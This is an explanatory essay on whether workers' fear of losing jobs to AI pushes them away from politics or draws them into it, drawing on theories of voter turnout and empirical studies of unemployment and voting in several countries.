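# Fear of Automation and Public Participation in Governing AI

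## What is being asked, and what public oversight of AI consists of

Fear of automation is the belief that a person may lose their job to technology. Researchers usually measure it by asking workers how likely they think this is, and they call the answer perceived job risk. The fear is far older than artificial intelligence (AI), but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 it has centred on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. It has since spread to office workers and graduates whom factory robots never threatened.

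Political participation means citizens' efforts to influence public decisions, for example by voting, petitioning, protesting, joining unions or parties, answering consultations, or standing for office. Citizens exercise democratic oversight of AI when they use these means and the courts to control how companies and governments develop and use the technology. The question is whether people who expect to lose work to AI participate less in politics (withdrawal) or more (mobilisation), and how either response would affect AI policy.

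### Two opposite expectations

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and know more about them than any ministry does. They have money for lobbying and a commercial reason to resist rules that slow them down, and governments want their investment. Public pressure is the main check on them, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs have the strongest reason to apply it. The worry is that the same expectation could persuade these workers that politicians cannot or will not protect them. If they stopped voting and writing to officials, those officials would hear mostly from firms and from people who stand to gain. The resulting rules would protect workers less, which would confirm their belief and lead more people to give up. This could begin before anyone loses a job, while governments are still settling the basic rules, and it could affect many more people than AI ever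 puts out of work. The University of Vienna has announced research in which people who thought AI destroys jobs were less engaged in politics. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, called the findings a warning signal.

One can argue the opposite just as firmly. People organise when they have something to lose, and workers who still have jobs also have a wage, colleagues who share the fear and perhaps union membership to help them fight. AI is an easier political target than most economic threats, such as recessions, because it has well-known companies behind it, bills before legislatures and data centres that need permits. The fear affects programmers and accountants as well as clerks, so it can mobilise people with the education and contacts that usually go with political activity. Politicians start competing over a worry that millions of voters share, which gives even uninterested voters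 something to vote on. On this view, the fear makes democratic oversight possible, since a subject as technical as AI would otherwise attract only specialists.

A person could also give up on elections but join a strike, so the kind of participation a researcher measures matters a great deal.

### How citizens can influence AI policy

Citizens have at least seven ways to influence AI policy, and people tried every one of them in 2025.

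- Elections. In November Georgia's voters unseated two Republican members of the state commission that sets electricity rates, after a campaign about rising bills and the power that data centres consume.
- Pressure on legislators. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. State officials, child-safety groups and musicians had lobbied against it.
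- Consultations, in which a government asks for written comments before it settles a rule or a plan. The White House did this for its AI Action Plan in February and March and received more than 10,000 comments.
- Petitions. In October the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. More than 100,000 people signed it.
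- Unions. California's labour federation sponsored a bill to limit employers' use of automated systems in disciplining and dismissing workers. The legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October.
- Local planning decisions. In August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre scheme called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use.
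- Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum of this kind on AI agents in June, with Meta and Cohere among the companies taking part.

These channels require different amounts of time and knowledge from citizens. Signing a petition takes a minute, and voting takes perhaps an hour plus any time spent considering the candidates. Consultations require the most knowledge, because a useful answer has to address the details of a draft plan within a few weeks, and companies and trade associations employ people to write such answers. Planning disputes take the most time, with evenings at hearings over several months, although residents need no technical training to talk about their own water supply. An assembly takes whole days, but its organisers bring in experts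 and often pay the participants. The organisers also choose who attends, so a worried worker cannot simply turn up. Unions spread the work, because members pay dues and officials read the proposed legislation, but a worker who loses the job often loses the membership too.

If hardship or anxiety leaves people with less time and attention, one would expect them to give up the more demanding forms of participation first and voting last. Much of the research on economic hardship measures turnout, the share of eligible people who vote in an election. Turnout data would not show that a worker who still votes has stopped going to hearings or answering consultations.

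### "Civic participation in AI" in the scholarly literature

Scholars use the phrase "civic participation in AI" much more loosely than the list above might suggest. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, collected 2,656 academic articles published between 1969 and 2022 and narrowed them to 121 that really dealt with both AI and public participation. They distinguish between AI as the reason people participate, as when police start using facial recognition, and AI as the medium through which they participate, as when a city offers services through a chatbot. Fear of automation concerns AI as the reason for participating.

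They then sorted the 121 articles into five themes. In the loosest, participation is a by-product of automating government. Services improve, and the authors count satisfied citizens as participants. A second group of articles treats AI as a channel for opinion, for example software that sorts the comments people send to Madrid's public consultations. This group includes the broadest idea of participation, from researchers in the Swiss city of St Gallen, who suggested that people communicate their needs through sensors when they drive on a lit road or throw out their rubbish. Other authors make participation measurable through citizens' juries or through algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm a system might do and often include a score for public feedback. Others are mainly interested in trust. In their view, experts decide and the public learns enough to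 accept the decision, typically through tools such as Finland's online course *Elements of AI*.

People get to contest a system, change it or have it dismantled only under the last theme, which Sieber and colleagues call "meaningful" participation. Several of these authors rely on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which rises from manipulating the public, through merely informing it, to citizen control. Sieber and colleagues conclude that, with few exceptions, the literature leaves the authority of experts unchallenged and avoids the subject of political power.

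Only deliberate attempts to influence a decision matter for the question of withdrawal and mobilisation. The St Gallen sense of "participating" is broader and includes taking the bins out, so it would cover even someone who had given up on politics altogether. The review's articles also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Many concern city governments buying software, and they offer little on jobs. However, some writers on "smart cities" in the review argue that citizens can never keep lasting control over a technology like AI, because communities mobilise around social and environmental issues and AI in general is not such an issue. If that is right, the loss of work may be the issue that mobilises people over AI.

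### Losing a job, working in an exposed job, and fearing the loss

Job loss, job exposure and perceived job risk are easy to confuse. A job is exposed if a given technology could largely do its tasks, whatever the worker believes. Perceived job risk is a person's belief that they are likely to lose their job to technology.

Marta, an invented hairdresser, has never lost a job. No language model can cut hair, so researchers who score occupations by their exposure to AI would put hers near the bottom. But she has read about layoffs, her nephew cannot find work as a junior programmer, and if a pollster asked, she would put the chance of losing her job to AI within two years at one in four. She has perceived job risk without high exposure or actual job loss. A translator who is certain that her clients will always want a human is exposed but not afraid. A call-centre agent whose employer replaced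 him with a chatbot has lost a job, but he may have stopped worrying if he has since retrained as an electrician.

Many workers are in Marta's position. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of about 25,000 US workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21% on average, and even workers in less exposed occupations put it at 16%. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. People who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers judge the danger by watching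 what the software can do, well before anyone they know is laid off.

Evidence about people who lost jobs may therefore be a poor guide to Marta. Any effect of job loss on voting may come from losing income, routine and workmates, all of which Marta still has. No politician can undo a past layoff, but a law might prevent the one she fears. That could make politics seem more worthwhile to her or, if she thinks nobody can stop the technology, a waste of time. Ordinary layoffs also fall more heavily on workers with less schooling, who vote less to begin with, while the occupations most exposed to AI include engineering and finance.

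The effect of fear on voting is also harder to isolate than the effect of job loss. Researchers can compare a person's voting before and after a layoff, but fear has no comparable date. It also often comes with general pessimism or distrust, which may themselves keep people from voting. Job loss and fear could still affect voting in the same way, for instance by reducing trust in government, but researchers have to show that separately for each.

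Pollsters add a further complication when they ask about the country instead of the respondent. Quartz reported that 71% of US adults in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work. This is societal concern, which a tenured judge could share without worrying about her own job.

### Jobs and fear in late 2026

The US labour market at the end of 2026 is weak in places but shows no general wave of AI layoffs. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, but this was because people left the labour force, and the number of jobs shrank by 6,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves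 out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The strongest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026 employment in the highly exposed group was 19% lower than if it had grown at the other group's rate. They found no similar gap among older workers. They do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, which shrinks when they account for education. Other researchers find little or no effect. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with different degrees of exposure as generative AI spread and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College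 Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection in October between its measures of AI use and employment (EconoTimes, 2026, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*).

Fear of job loss is much more widespread than job loss itself by any of these measures. The average US worker in the survey by Hartley and colleagues saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Before March 2026 they asked that question only of people who used AI at work, so the figure for all workers comes from a single wave. It is still very high, given that workers in a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%. Individual estimates varied widely. Of workers who did not use AI on the job, 53% thought their risk was below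 5%, while one in ten of those who did use it thought the risk was above 50%.

By contrast, Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that only about 3% of 1,250 employed Americans told the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2026 that they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Twice as many had found a job that did not exist before AI. The 3% figure is rough. It would amount to several million people, roughly twenty times Goldman's count, and as Dixon notes, workers can hardly be certain why they lost a job. The survey also missed anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another, because it covered only employed people. But these errors would have to be very large to bring 3% over three and a half years up to the 20% that workers expect over two.

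The fear still has a basis. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers there are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise trace the gap for young workers mainly to employers hiring fewer of them. Layoff counts do not include graduates whom nobody hires. And workers who see colleagues spend months looking for work have good reason to fear losing their own jobs, even if the risk of losing them has not changed.

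## Why economic threat might keep people from politics or draw them in

Political scientists developed most of their theories of hardship and participation for people who had already lost a job. Each theory describes a chain of steps, some of which happen only after a layoff, so a theory that fits an unemployed welder may not apply to Marta, the hairdresser who still has her job and thinks AI may take it.

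### How hardship could keep people away

The usual explanation is lack of time. Steven Rosenstone, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that people vote with whatever time and attention they have to spare, and that a layoff uses up both. The newly unemployed have to claim benefits and look for work, and these tasks "are likely to drive out thoughts about politics" (quoted in Aytaç, Rau and Stokes 2018, *Beyond Opportunity Costs*). After a while people adjust and return to the polls. This is called opportunity-cost theory, after the economists' term for what a person gives up by spending time on one thing instead of another.

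Aytaç and colleagues doubt that lack of time is the real problem. Losing a job frees about forty hours a week, plus the commute, and time-use surveys show that jobless Americans spend more time on television, sleep and family care than employed people do. That looks more like withdrawal than busyness. The theory also predicts little for Marta, who has no benefits to claim. She might spend her evenings retraining or work extra hours to build up savings, but she chooses when to do that and could easily leave an hour free on election day. Worry could still take up her attention. *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024), a Norwegian master's thesis with a useful review of these theories, lists uncertainty about the future among the burdens that push politics out of people's minds, and that uncertainty can start well before a layoff.

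Another explanation is self-blame. People who lose a job often take it as a personal failure and feel sad, guilty or ashamed, which discourages them from joining others in political action. Even Rosenstone quoted an unemployed person who talked about "beating yourself up". The effect should be strongest when jobs are plentiful, because someone out of work then knows few people in the same position and has little reason to blame the economy. Marta has not failed at anything yet, and AI threatens whole occupations at once, so she has less cause for shame than a worker whose manager singled her out. She might still blame herself for picking the wrong trade.

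People also learn politics at work. They hear colleagues argue about it, practise speaking in meetings and sometimes vote on workplace matters, and politically active workmates draw them in. Grøtting notes that this may matter most for the young, because political habits formed early tend to last. Losing a job takes away these opportunities, but people who only fear losing one still have them. Graduates who can't find work are most at risk of missing out, whether or not they fear AI.

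Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand and influence politics (internal efficacy) and that government can and will respond (external efficacy). A long, unsuccessful job search may damage internal efficacy, because people who stop trusting their own abilities may also stop trusting their political judgement. Unemployed people may lose external efficacy too, if they conclude that politicians care only about the employed majority. Loss of external efficacy is the withdrawal mechanism that most plainly applies before any job loss, because Marta can trust her own judgement and still think that no government will do anything about AI.

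A worker might believe that government won't protect her from AI for either of two reasons. If she thinks governments cannot control the technology, she has nobody to be angry with and nothing to demand. If she thinks they could control it but won't, because the companies have bought them off, her external efficacy falls just as much, but she has someone to blame. In both cases she would answer "no" to a survey question on whether government will protect workers from AI.

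### How hardship could draw people in

Economic threat might draw people into politics by giving them a grievance. Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba argued in 1979 that people turn to politics more readily to put something right than to express satisfaction. An unemployed voter can vote against the government that was in office when they lost their job, or for the party that promises more jobs or better benefits. Marta has nothing to punish a government for yet, so her grievance can draw her in only if a party offers a law that might save her job.

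Charles and Stephens (2012), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that higher employment lowered turnout in most types of election, and that people who gained a job became less informed about politics. They prefer an explanation based on information. People who work have less leisure and so follow the news less, and people who know little about the candidates are less likely to vote. The effect should be smallest in presidential elections, which are hard to avoid hearing about, and larger in contests for governor or state legislature. Lack of information would also explain why some people who have already made the trip to the polling station fill in the top of the ballot and leave the rest blank.

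Charles and Stephens support their argument by noting that unemployed Americans watched 201 minutes of television on a weekday, compared with 106 for employed people. They presume that some of the extra viewing is political. Aytaç and colleagues also cite the extra television, but as a sign that the jobless have withdrawn. Neither interpretation can be right for everyone, and we would need to know what people watched to judge between them. The question hardly applies to Marta, because she still works full time and her fear gives her no extra leisure.

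People also take part because someone asks them to. Rosenstone made this argument with John Mark Hansen in *Mobilization, Participation, and American Democracy* (1993). According to Wikisum's *Rosenstone and Hansen*, an archived set of students' notes on the book, politicians approach people who are likely to respond and can be reached through existing networks, and they do so when an issue is prominent and a decision is near. Jobs and unions are among those networks. A layoff therefore makes people harder to recruit, whereas a union member who fears losing their job can still be reached through the union and has a new reason to respond.

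Unions have reasons to concentrate on their members. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) report US research finding that where unions were strong, workers in routine jobs kept their earnings, but the number of those jobs shrank faster. They suggest that unions protect existing members at the expense of new jobs. If unions treat AI the same way, they will mobilise worried members and do less for graduates who cannot get hired.

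### What a single vote is worth

Many of these mechanisms fit into a formula that economists and political scientists use for the decision to vote. Anthony Downs proposed the basic version in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended it in 1968. A person votes if R is greater than zero, where

R = pB − C + D

- R is the net reward from voting.
- p is the probability that this one vote decides the election.
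- B is how much better off the person would be if the preferred candidate won instead of the opponent.
- C is the cost of voting, including the effort of learning about the candidates and getting to the polling station.
- D is what the person gains from the act itself, whoever wins. Geys, in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout*, a 2006 review, divides it into the satisfaction of doing one's duty and the pleasure of cheering one candidate or booing another.

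Lack of time raises the burden of voting (C), and free time for following the news lowers it. Grievance should raise the benefit a voter expects from one candidate winning instead of the other (B), but only if the candidates differ. A frightening forecast about AI does not raise B if both candidates would respond to it in the same way.

Suppose Marta has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding a close state election. Her candidate promises to stop employers replacing staff with AI, and she thinks a victory would be worth $20,000 to her. Voting costs her $10 in time and bus fares. Then pB is 20 cents and R is 20 cents minus $10 plus D, so she votes only if D is more than $9.80. These odds are generous. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) puts the chance of deciding a US presidential election at about 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, which would make pB a fifth of a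 cent at most.

Now suppose she decides that nobody can stop automation. Her candidate's promise is then worth nothing to her, so B shrinks. Even if B falls to zero, her reason to vote drops by only 20 cents, which would keep her at home only if her D were between $9.80 and $10. If such beliefs change the behaviour of many people, they must do so mainly through D. Marta might feel that she owes nothing to a system that cannot protect her, or find no candidate worth cheering, and a fall in D from $12 to $9 would be enough to keep her at home. B also need not fall to zero, since someone who thinks automation is unstoppable can still care which party would pay displaced workers more generous benefits.

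D is a problem because it can explain any choice. If a person votes, D was large, and if not, D was small. Ordeshook acknowledged this in a 2006 note on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, the article he had written with Riker. They had wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how close an election is, but adding D raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. Geys thinks the expressive version avoids the tautology only if researchers can identify why some people want to express a preference and others do not. Studies of fear of automation would therefore need to measure people's sense of duty or anger directly, because inferring it from whether they voted would be circular.

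B can still matter in Edlin and colleagues' model, where voters care a little about other people. In a larger electorate, a single vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. When each of two candidates is sure to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, p in their model is about 1/(0.12n), where n is the number of voters. Marta's odds of 1 in 100,000 would then fit an election with about 830,000 voters, in a state of perhaps 2.5 million people. If she thinks the better candidate would be worth $10 to each resident, the total is $25 million, and her vote is worth an expected $250 to the state. If she values a dollar for a stranger at a tenth of a dollar for herself, that is worth $25 to her, more than the $10 cost even if D is zero.

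Fatalism about automation matters much more for a voter like this. If she now thinks the better candidate would be worth only $3 per person, the $25 falls to $7.50, and she stays at home unless she feels some duty to vote. Worry about jobs across the country could therefore affect her vote far more than worry about her own job, which still counts for only cents. I find this more plausible than voters ignoring consequences entirely, though it depends on people having some rough idea of such tiny probabilities.

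A vote is more likely to be decisive in a small group. In a strike ballot of 400 union members expected to be equally close, the same formula gives each vote about a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the result. A contract clause worth $2,000 to Marta would then be worth about $40 as a reason to vote, or nothing if she believed the clause could not work.

### What fear, anger and sadness do

Psychologists distinguish between negative emotions that move people to act and those that make them retreat. They class anger as an approach emotion. Angry people feel surer of what has happened and more able to change it, and they accept more risk. Sadness, shame and guilt have the opposite effect.

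The effect of fear is harder to predict, and fear matters most for people who have not lost anything yet. Phillips and Plutzer (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, describe two theories. In appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people judge their situation, fear comes from uncertainty and leads people to withdraw from a threat, so they would be expected to avoid the more demanding kinds of political action. In affective intelligence theory, fear makes people watch for danger, look for information and rely less on habit, which might lead habitual nonvoters to start voting and habitual voters to reconsider. On either theory, a frightened worker could read more about AI while avoiding a strike.

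Valentino, Brader and colleagues (2011), in *Election night's alright for fighting*, found that anger mobilised people more than anxiety or enthusiasm did. Their evidence came from an experiment, a survey of the 2008 electorate and US election studies from 1980 to 2004. Phillips and Plutzer got a different result. In four surveys before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked Americans what made them angry and what worried them most about where the country was heading, then checked official records to see whether about 2,000 of them had voted. People who were more worried were more likely to vote, even after accounting for whether they had voted in 2016. Anger had no clear effect in the sample as a whole.

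Anger predicted turnout among the half of the sample asked about anger at "American politics today". In that group, turnout was about seven percentage points higher among people with the maximum level of anger than among those with a middling level. Among people asked about the news in general, anger made almost no difference. The gap between the two halves was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. The evidence is firmer that, among people who had not voted, angrier ones were more likely to claim they had. Studies that rely on self-reported voting will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of anger.

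The finding on worry gives some support to the idea that economic threat draws people into politics, but the worry was about the country's future, not the respondent's own job. Also, Phillips and Plutzer only measured emotions and did not induce them, so something else may have made people both worried and politically active.

There is better evidence that anger can cause voting. For *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating Villains to Increase Voter Participation* (2025), Huber, Gerber and colleagues worked with civic groups that mailed messages to voters in Mississippi in 2014 and Florida in 2019. One message asked people to think of a political figure they could not stand and imagine how happy that person would be if people like them did not vote. It raised turnout by 1.7 percentage points in Mississippi and 1.3 in Florida. The message gave readers an opponent and an immediate way to thwart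 that person.

### Why anger needs a culprit

People can get angry whenever something keeps them from getting what they want. Aytaç and colleagues, drawing on the psychology of emotion, say this anger is stronger when people think the setback is unfair, think someone caused it on purpose, and see something they can do about it. In a recession, opposition candidates encourage all three beliefs by telling the unemployed that the government is to blame and that they can vote it out. The unemployed then stop blaming themselves and become angry, which brings them back to the polls.

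Opposition candidates have little reason to talk about unemployment when it is low, because low unemployment makes the government look good. In 1992, with unemployment at about 7.5%, Bill Clinton used the word "jobs" thirteen times when he accepted the Democratic nomination for president. Four years later, when the rate was well under 6%, his Republican challenger Bob Dole used it twice in his own acceptance speech. Aytaç and colleagues conclude that unemployed people hear who is to blame mainly when unemployment is high.

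Fear of automation does not follow the unemployment rate so closely, because workers can fear a future layoff while few people are out of work. A challenger could therefore campaign on the jobs that AI might destroy even when unemployment is low. It is less certain that such a campaign would motivate people like Marta. When Aytaç and colleagues tested a message blaming politicians for unemployment, it made unemployed people angrier and more willing to vote but had no effect on 810 people with jobs. However, they did not look separately at employed people who feared a layoff.

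Workers may also fail to blame technology for their difficulties, and Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why. Technological change is complex and hard to see, since a firm that buys new software may just stop replacing people who leave. People find conflicts between their own group and outsiders more convincing as explanations. And politicians who gain more from attacking trade or immigration have an interest in blaming those instead. The resulting anger may bring people to the polls, but they will ask for tariffs or border controls and put little pressure on AI policy.

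Gallego and Kurer wrote before ChatGPT appeared, when automation mostly meant industrial robots and office software. AI is a clearer target for anger because well-known companies make it, but their executives are not elected. Anger at them is more likely to lead to petitions, strikes or hearings about data centres than to votes, unless a candidate persuades voters that the government let the companies threaten their jobs.

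### What the mechanisms predict

Most of the theories concern people already out of work, so the predictions below for people who fear losing a job are inferences. "More" and "less" mean more and less political participation.

| Mechanism | After losing a job | Fearing job loss while unemployment is low | Fearing job loss while unemployment is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce time and money | Less at first, then recovery | Little change | Slightly less, if people retrain or work longer hours |
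| Depression and self-blame | Less, especially when few others are jobless | Little change | Little change |
| Lost workplace ties and civic skills | Less, with lasting effects on the young | No change | No change while the job lasts |
| Low political efficacy | Less | Less, if people think nobody can control AI | Less, unless politicians offer a credible remedy |
| Grievance | More | More, if candidates differ on AI | More, as protection of jobs becomes an election issue |
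| Anger at a culprit | More, if politicians or others supply one | Little change, unless a campaign takes up AI | More, though people may blame trade or immigration |
| Free time for political information | More, mainly in less prominent elections | No change | No change |
| Recruitment by parties and unions | Less, as people drop out of networks | More, where a union or party takes up AI | More, as parties compete over jobs |
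| Worry | Unclear, as sadness may replace it | More voting, perhaps less costly action | The same, but stronger |

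## What people who lose their jobs do at election time

In late 1931 researchers from Vienna began studying Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library as before, although it had stopped charging for loans, and many gave up their newspapers and clubs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933, and it became the classic evidence that unemployment makes people withdraw from public life.

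Schlozman and Verba came to a different conclusion in 1979 from a survey of American workers. Unemployed people took less part in politics than people with jobs, but mostly because of differences that existed before the layoff, such as having less schooling. Researchers call this selection, a difference that existed before an event and can be mistaken for its effect. People who leave school early are more likely to lose a job and less likely to vote, so the unemployed would vote less even if layoffs had no effect on voting. As later researchers have found better ways to remove selection, the apparent effect of unemployment has shrunk.

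### Twenty American elections

Aytaç and colleagues tested their theory about blame and anger with data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks Americans in November of election years whether they voted. The survey covers about 112,000 people per election. Even in 2000, the election year with the lowest unemployment in the study, it included more than 2,300 people who were out of work and looking for a job. For each of 20 national elections from 1974 to 2014, they compared unemployed people with employed people of similar age, race, income and marital status.

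Being unemployed lowered reported turnout in nearly every election, and the drop was statistically significant in 18 of the 20. The drop was 7.6 percentage points in 1982, when the unemployment rate was the highest of the period, and 7.0 points in 2000, when the rate was the lowest. So the state of the economy made little difference to the initial effect of losing a job.

Turnout among people who stayed out of work recovered more when unemployment was higher. In 1982, people who had been out of work for 11 to 14 weeks were 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than people who had lost their jobs within the past month, which closes about half of the turnout gap. In 2000 the same recovery was only 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Rosenstone had found such a recovery in the 1974 election. Aytaç and colleagues found that it usually appears only when more than about 5.7% of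 the workforce is unemployed, though three of the 20 elections don't fit this pattern. The exact cutoff matters less because a separate analysis of all 20 elections together also showed a stronger recovery in years of higher unemployment.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well below that threshold. If the pattern still holds, Americans who lose a job to AI in today's labour market will take longer to start voting again than people who lost theirs in the early 1980s recession.

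There are two reasons to be cautious about the recovery. First, it comes from comparing people who have been jobless for three months with people who have been jobless for a few weeks, and the two groups may never have voted at the same rate. Aytaç and colleagues found no significant differences between the characteristics of the unemployed in good and bad years, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain. Second, the survey relies on people's own reports of whether they voted. Phillips and Plutzer found that angry nonvoters were more likely to claim they had voted, so if recession campaigns make unemployed people angry, some of the recovery could be false reports.

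### An experiment with blame

To find out why the jobless might return to the polls, Aytaç and colleagues recruited 750 unemployed Americans online in October 2016, about three weeks before the presidential election. They analysed the answers of the 706 who passed an attention check. A third read nothing. Another third read a short news story about an unemployed woman struggling to find work, to test whether it helps to know that others are in the same position. The rest read the same story followed by a text that blamed politicians and the government for unemployment, much as a challenger would in a campaign.

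The story alone made people feel less guilty about being unemployed but no more willing to vote. The blaming text made them angrier and raised their stated likelihood of voting by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Two-thirds of the people who read nothing already said they were very likely or certain to vote, which left little room for an increase. Among people who had not voted in 2012, the text raised the stated likelihood by about half a point. For comparison, having voted in 2012 was associated with a stated likelihood about one point higher.

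The experiment measured intentions, which people often fail to act on. The text also increased guilt, though less than it increased anger. Aytaç and colleagues suspect that upset participants gave high scores to every negative emotion. The experiment therefore provides fairly clear evidence that blame can make unemployed people more willing to vote, but weaker evidence that anger is the reason.

In a pilot a few months earlier, the blaming text had no effect on 810 employed people. This suggests that such a message works only on people who have a loss of their own to be angry about, and workers who only fear AI have not lost anything yet.

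The experiment does not rule out that fear of losing a job has the same effect as losing one. If a fifth of the 810 had been afraid of being laid off and had responded as strongly as the unemployed did, the average for the whole sample would have risen by only about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, too little for an experiment with a few hundred people in each group to detect. The text was also about existing unemployment, whereas a worker who expects AI to take her job in two years would need to hear that politicians are failing to prevent it.

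### Comparing people with themselves

A better way to deal with selection is to follow the same people over several elections. Two invented Norwegians illustrate why. Kari votes in every election and has never been out of work. Jonas left school early, is often between jobs and votes in about half of all elections, whether he has work or not. Comparing the two would suggest that unemployment halves turnout. Comparing Jonas's turnout when he has a job with his turnout when he doesn't would correctly show that unemployment has no effect on whether he votes.

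Grøtting made this comparison for 977,404 Norwegians aged 25 to 62, using official records instead of survey answers. The records cover the elections of September 2015, 2017 and 2019 in 27 municipalities, and show who voted and who was registered as unemployed in each month. She then added one safeguard after another:

- With no adjustment, unemployed people were 14.3 points less likely to vote than everyone else.
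- Adjusting for age, sex, education, income, immigrant background and place of residence reduced the gap to 3.1 points.
- Comparing each person with themselves at other elections reversed it. People were 2.5 points more likely to vote when they were unemployed.
- Allowing for unemployment in the previous two years left an increase of 2.1 points.

Her simplest evidence for selection needs no statistical model. People who were out of work at the 2019 election, for example, had already voted less in 2015 than people who had jobs in 2019, and a layoff in 2019 cannot have caused that earlier gap.

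Unemployment raised turnout most among people who were out of work in the month of the election. A spell that had ended within the past year raised it by 0.7 points, one that had ended a year or two earlier raised it by 0.3 points, and older spells made no difference. Rosenstone's theory predicts the reverse, because the newly unemployed should be the busiest and most distracted. Grøtting suggests that being out of work gives people time to follow the campaign, or a more immediate interest in its result. In a survey after the 2019 election, about half of Norwegian nonvoters said they had not had time to vote, and about half said they knew too little about the parties.

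The within-person comparison controls for everything about Jonas that stays the same, such as his upbringing, but not for things that change. A serious illness, for example, could cause him both to lose his job and to miss the election. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed in the Norwegian data, so if they then vote less, their turnout while job-seeking will look unusually high. With only three elections, Grøtting also has to judge each person's normal voting behaviour from one or two observations.

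### Sweden, Britain and Bologna

Studies with similar methods elsewhere have mostly found that unemployment lowers turnout. Two of them use Swedish registers and share an author, Marcus Österman. One of these, *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023), followed individuals over nine elections between 1970 and 2018. Turnout fell modestly both after unemployment in general and after the loss of a relatively well-paid job, and young people accounted for most of the fall. The effect was smaller for people who had worked in places where most of their colleagues voted, which fits the idea that people learn politics at work. Grøtting notes, however, that this difference is not statistically significant.

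Österman and Lindgren (2023), in *Does high unemployment mobilize the unemployed?*, asked whether the unemployed behave differently when many other people are out of work. Grøtting cites their study as further evidence that unemployment lowers turnout even when researchers compare the same people over time. She also warns, based on it, that the kind of person who loses a job changes over the business cycle.

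*Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) uses two linked household surveys that followed 11,375 people in Britain between 1991 and 2020. It counts people as affected from their first observed spell of unemployment onwards, even if they soon find another job. On average, their turnout fell by about two percentage points, or 5% of a standard deviation. The estimate was almost the same but no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that also let each person's turnout follow its own path with age. The evidence for an average effect in Britain is therefore weak, although Azzollini found a much larger effect among young people.

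Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, used the same British surveys but counted only redundancies and dismissals. They followed workers for up to ten years after they lost their jobs and compared them with workers who had kept theirs, giving more weight to those with similar earlier voting and party support. Losing a job had a lasting effect on support for the governing party, but its effects on political engagement faded sooner. People who lost their jobs were much more opposed to the European Union than other workers, but they had mostly held that view beforehand.

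Job loss also means losing income, and a study of the Italian city of Bologna examines the effect of income loss separately. Bellettini, Berti Ceroni and colleagues (2026), in *Who turns out to vote?*, matched residents' tax records to voting records from four elections between 2004 and 2013. In the second-poorest fifth of the population, a large fall in household income in the year before an election lowered turnout by 6.1 percentage points, from an average of 77%. In the richest fifth, it lowered turnout by 2.6 points. They could not measure large losses in the poorest fifth, where many people had too little taxable income to lose. These figures compare different people with similar incomes, but income loss also lowered turnout when Bellettini and colleagues compared the same people across elections.

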